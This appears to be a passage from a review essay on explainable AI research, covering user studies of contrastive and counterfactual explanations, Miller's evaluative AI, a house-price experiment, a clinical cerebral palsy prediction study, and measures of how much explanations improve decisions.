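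In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the choice of foil may have been the reason. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered why it had not tossed the pancake instead. This left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants who had never thought of tossing it may have wanted to know this, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves. The study measured effectiveness by trust and other self-reports, so it doesn't show whether contrastive explanations help people predict an agent or notice its mistakes.

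### Six explanations of a refused loan

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, and their co-authors asked 698 people in the United States to imagine receiving an automated decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each participant read one scenario and ranked six explanations of it:

- a complete explanation, which listed all the causes;
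- a counterfactual;
- a comparison with someone who got the opposite result;
- a comparison with the participant's own past, when the result was different;
- two versions of a comparison with someone who got the same result, one brief and one detailed.

Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest on every measure, including understandability, trust and usefulness. This goes against Miller's view that people want one or two selected causes. The counterfactual ranked second to last for sufficiency and understandability. For the refused loan, however, participants most often preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant, perhaps because someone who has been refused wants to know what would have led to approval.

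In these studies, the comparisons with someone who got the same result come closest to associative explanations, since they present a similar case without showing what would change the outcome. The brief version ranked last on every measure, and the detailed version ranked second to last on trust and usefulness. These results give Miller's prediction some support, although the comparisons used a single similar case rather than statistics.

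The participants' comments suggest a reason to interpret their preferences cautiously. About one in five mentioned particular inputs they considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, they liked explanations that mentioned income or employment because they already believed that these matter to lenders. If a model used an unexpected input, an accurate explanation might therefore score worse than a familiar but false one. Participants also saw all six explanations together, which may have made the brief ones look incomplete.

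### Bluster and Prudence

Miller has since argued, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (2023), that explaining a recommendation is often the wrong way to help someone decide. The paper compares two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Most decision-support systems behave like Bluster, who always tells you which answer seems right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

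Miller makes three arguments against systems that recommend a decision and explain it. First, experiments show that people often accept a system's recommendation when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Adding an explanation often fails to correct this, because many people pay little attention to it. Second, a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, whereas good decision-makers look for evidence against their favourite. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their initial idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then tried to refute it made the best decisions. Third, the system decides which option to discuss, which takes control away from the person responsible for the decision.

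When a doctor asks why a program diagnosed one skin disease rather than another, a contrastive explanation gives reasons for the program's diagnosis and against the alternative. Miller calls this persuasive, because it doesn't help the doctor work out whether the alternative might be right.

Miller's proposed replacement, evaluative AI, does not necessarily recommend anything. In the paper's example, a program analyzes a picture of a skin lesion and narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program lists evidence for it, such as occasional bleeding, and evidence against it, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape. The doctor can then do the same for the other diagnoses before deciding.

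Miller intends this for important decisions that people have time to consider, and admits that it may not work. People who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and evaluating several options takes more effort. In earlier experiments, designs that made people think before seeing a recommendation reduced over-reliance slightly, but participants liked them least. The audience's preference for Prudence is therefore weak evidence that people would choose to use such a system or make better decisions with it.

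### An experiment with house prices

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built such a system using the weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable an input is under one hypothesis than under the alternatives. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three prices to show their confidence in each.

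The experimenters chose the houses so that the model's predictions were wrong for half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, without a prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
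|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a participant's confidence in an answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The evaluative group did significantly better than the other two groups and took no longer. But all the groups found the task hard. Someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

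Compared with a recommendation, the evaluative design cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by 6.6. The benefit outweighs the harm when the model is wrong half the time, but most useful models are more accurate than that. If the same percentages held for a more accurate model, people would give fewer correct answers with the evaluative design than with a recommendation once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This threshold assumes the best case for the design, in which everyone it kept from copying a wrong prediction found the right price.

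The evaluative group also saw evidence about three prices, while the others saw evidence about one. The improvement could have come from this extra evidence or from the lack of a recommendation. A fourth group with both the recommendation and all the evidence would have helped separate these two causes.

In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained their answers in writing. Those in the evaluative group used the evidence more often than the others, who relied more on what they already knew about houses. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, so everyone in the evaluative group chose it, but the real price was high. Le and colleagues call such evidence deceptive. Evidence calculated from a model can mislead people much as the model's recommendation can.

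### An associative measure returns

Miller's survey ranked associative reasoning below the other two kinds for answering why-questions. The weight of evidence, an associative measure, is central to a system that Miller later helped design, so the later work may seem to contradict the survey.

Evaluative AI mostly answers a different question from ordinary explainable AI. Miller writes that when a program diagnoses a patient, ordinary explainable AI seeks to explain the diagnosis, using hypotheses about how the program reached it, while evaluative AI seeks to explain the patient's symptoms, using diseases as the hypotheses. Similarly, Ana asks about the model's decision, while a loan officer might ask whether she would repay. With the default rates used earlier, 130 of the 240 applicants who would default have missed a payment, compared with 370 of the 1,760 who would repay, so a missed payment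 is about 2.6 times as common among those who would default. The officer can use this ratio even though the missed payment doesn't cause anyone to default, but it doesn't tell Ana what would have changed the model's decision.

The experiment compared different ways of presenting weights of evidence. None of the three groups saw a counterfactual, so the experiment doesn't show that associative explanations work better than counterfactual ones either.

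Miller maintains that the survey's four properties of good explanation, including that explanations are causal, still apply to evaluative AI. The weight of evidence is contrastive, since it compares one hypothesis with others, and a system can select the largest weights. But it is not causal, which matters if the decision is about what to do. For example, strong evidence that a patient has a disease is not evidence that a treatment will help.

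Miller also expects evaluative AI to help people understand how the system works. This is plausible for the house-price model, which makes its predictions by combining the same probabilities that produce the weights. Evaluative AI would not help in this way at Ana's bank, where owning a home is evidence against a refusal even though the model ignores housing.

### Watching clinicians use a prediction

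For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team had assumed clinicians would want technical explanations of how the model works. When asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they wanted, so the team watched them try the system on nine infants.

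The model gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what in the video the estimate was based on. The developers then noticed that when colleagues disagreed about another child, one of them settled it by replaying a ten-second clip until the others saw what she meant. The developers added a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with a high estimate and judge for themselves.

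The eighth infant was the hardest test because the model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians considered the child low-risk. The graph led one clinician to rewatch the video and carry out a further assessment, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to follow the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI, because the clinicians used the graph to test the model's estimate against their own judgement. Unlike the system Miller proposes, this one gave an answer and offered no separate evidence against it. The graph only shows where to look, not why the model gave a clip a high estimate, but that was apparently enough for experts who could interpret the movements themselves. Ana couldn't use such a graph, because she has no independent way of judging how the lender's model should treat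 her form.

The study is better evidence about trust than about decisions. To protect the children, the team showed the clinicians the predictions only after they had decided on treatment. Nine cases are also too few to tell whether the graph made anyone more accurate.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations by how much they improve decisions. They distinguish three quantities, which can be illustrated with a loan officer's decisions. Suppose each repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and each default costs it 5. Among the 2,000 applicants, 240 would default, and the missed payment is the only entry on the form that helps predict which ones.

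An officer who knew only the overall default rate would do best by lending to everyone, which earns 1,760 − 1,200 = 560 units. An officer who used the form perfectly would refuse the 500 applicants with a missed payment and earn 1,390 − 550 = 840 units.

- The theoretic value is the difference, 280. No explanation can add more than this for an officer who would otherwise do as well as possible with the default rate alone.
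- The human-complementary value is the part that people's own decisions don't already capture. If officers without an explanation refuse a random half of the 500, they earn 700, which leaves 140 to gain.
- The behavioural value is what the explanation actually adds. If officers who see it refuse 400 of the 500 at random, they earn 784, so it is worth 84.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who sees the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. The theorem assumes that this decision-maker already knows how the inputs, predictions and facts are related. Such explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal. Ana doesn't know the lender's rule, so the theorem doesn't imply that an explanation would be useless to her.

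They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's predictions raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the information the explanations gave about the model. Comparing the real highlights only with no highlights would not have revealed this.

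In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about two points, and even explanations written by experts made no difference. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already used in their own judgements. Researchers could have discovered this beforehand by testing a few people without explanations. The result is little evidence of whether those explanations would be useful in a harder task.

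A direct test of Miller's prediction would give some refused applicants a statistic about people like them and others a counterfactual, then ask everyone to choose what to change before applying again. It would also need a group with no explanation, to show how many would have chosen correctly anyway, and a group with an uninformative explanation, to show how much extra text helps regardless of what it says. None of these experiments made that comparison. They show that people often rate counterfactual explanations highly, especially after a refusal, but not how much more a counterfactual would help Ana choose than a statistic would.
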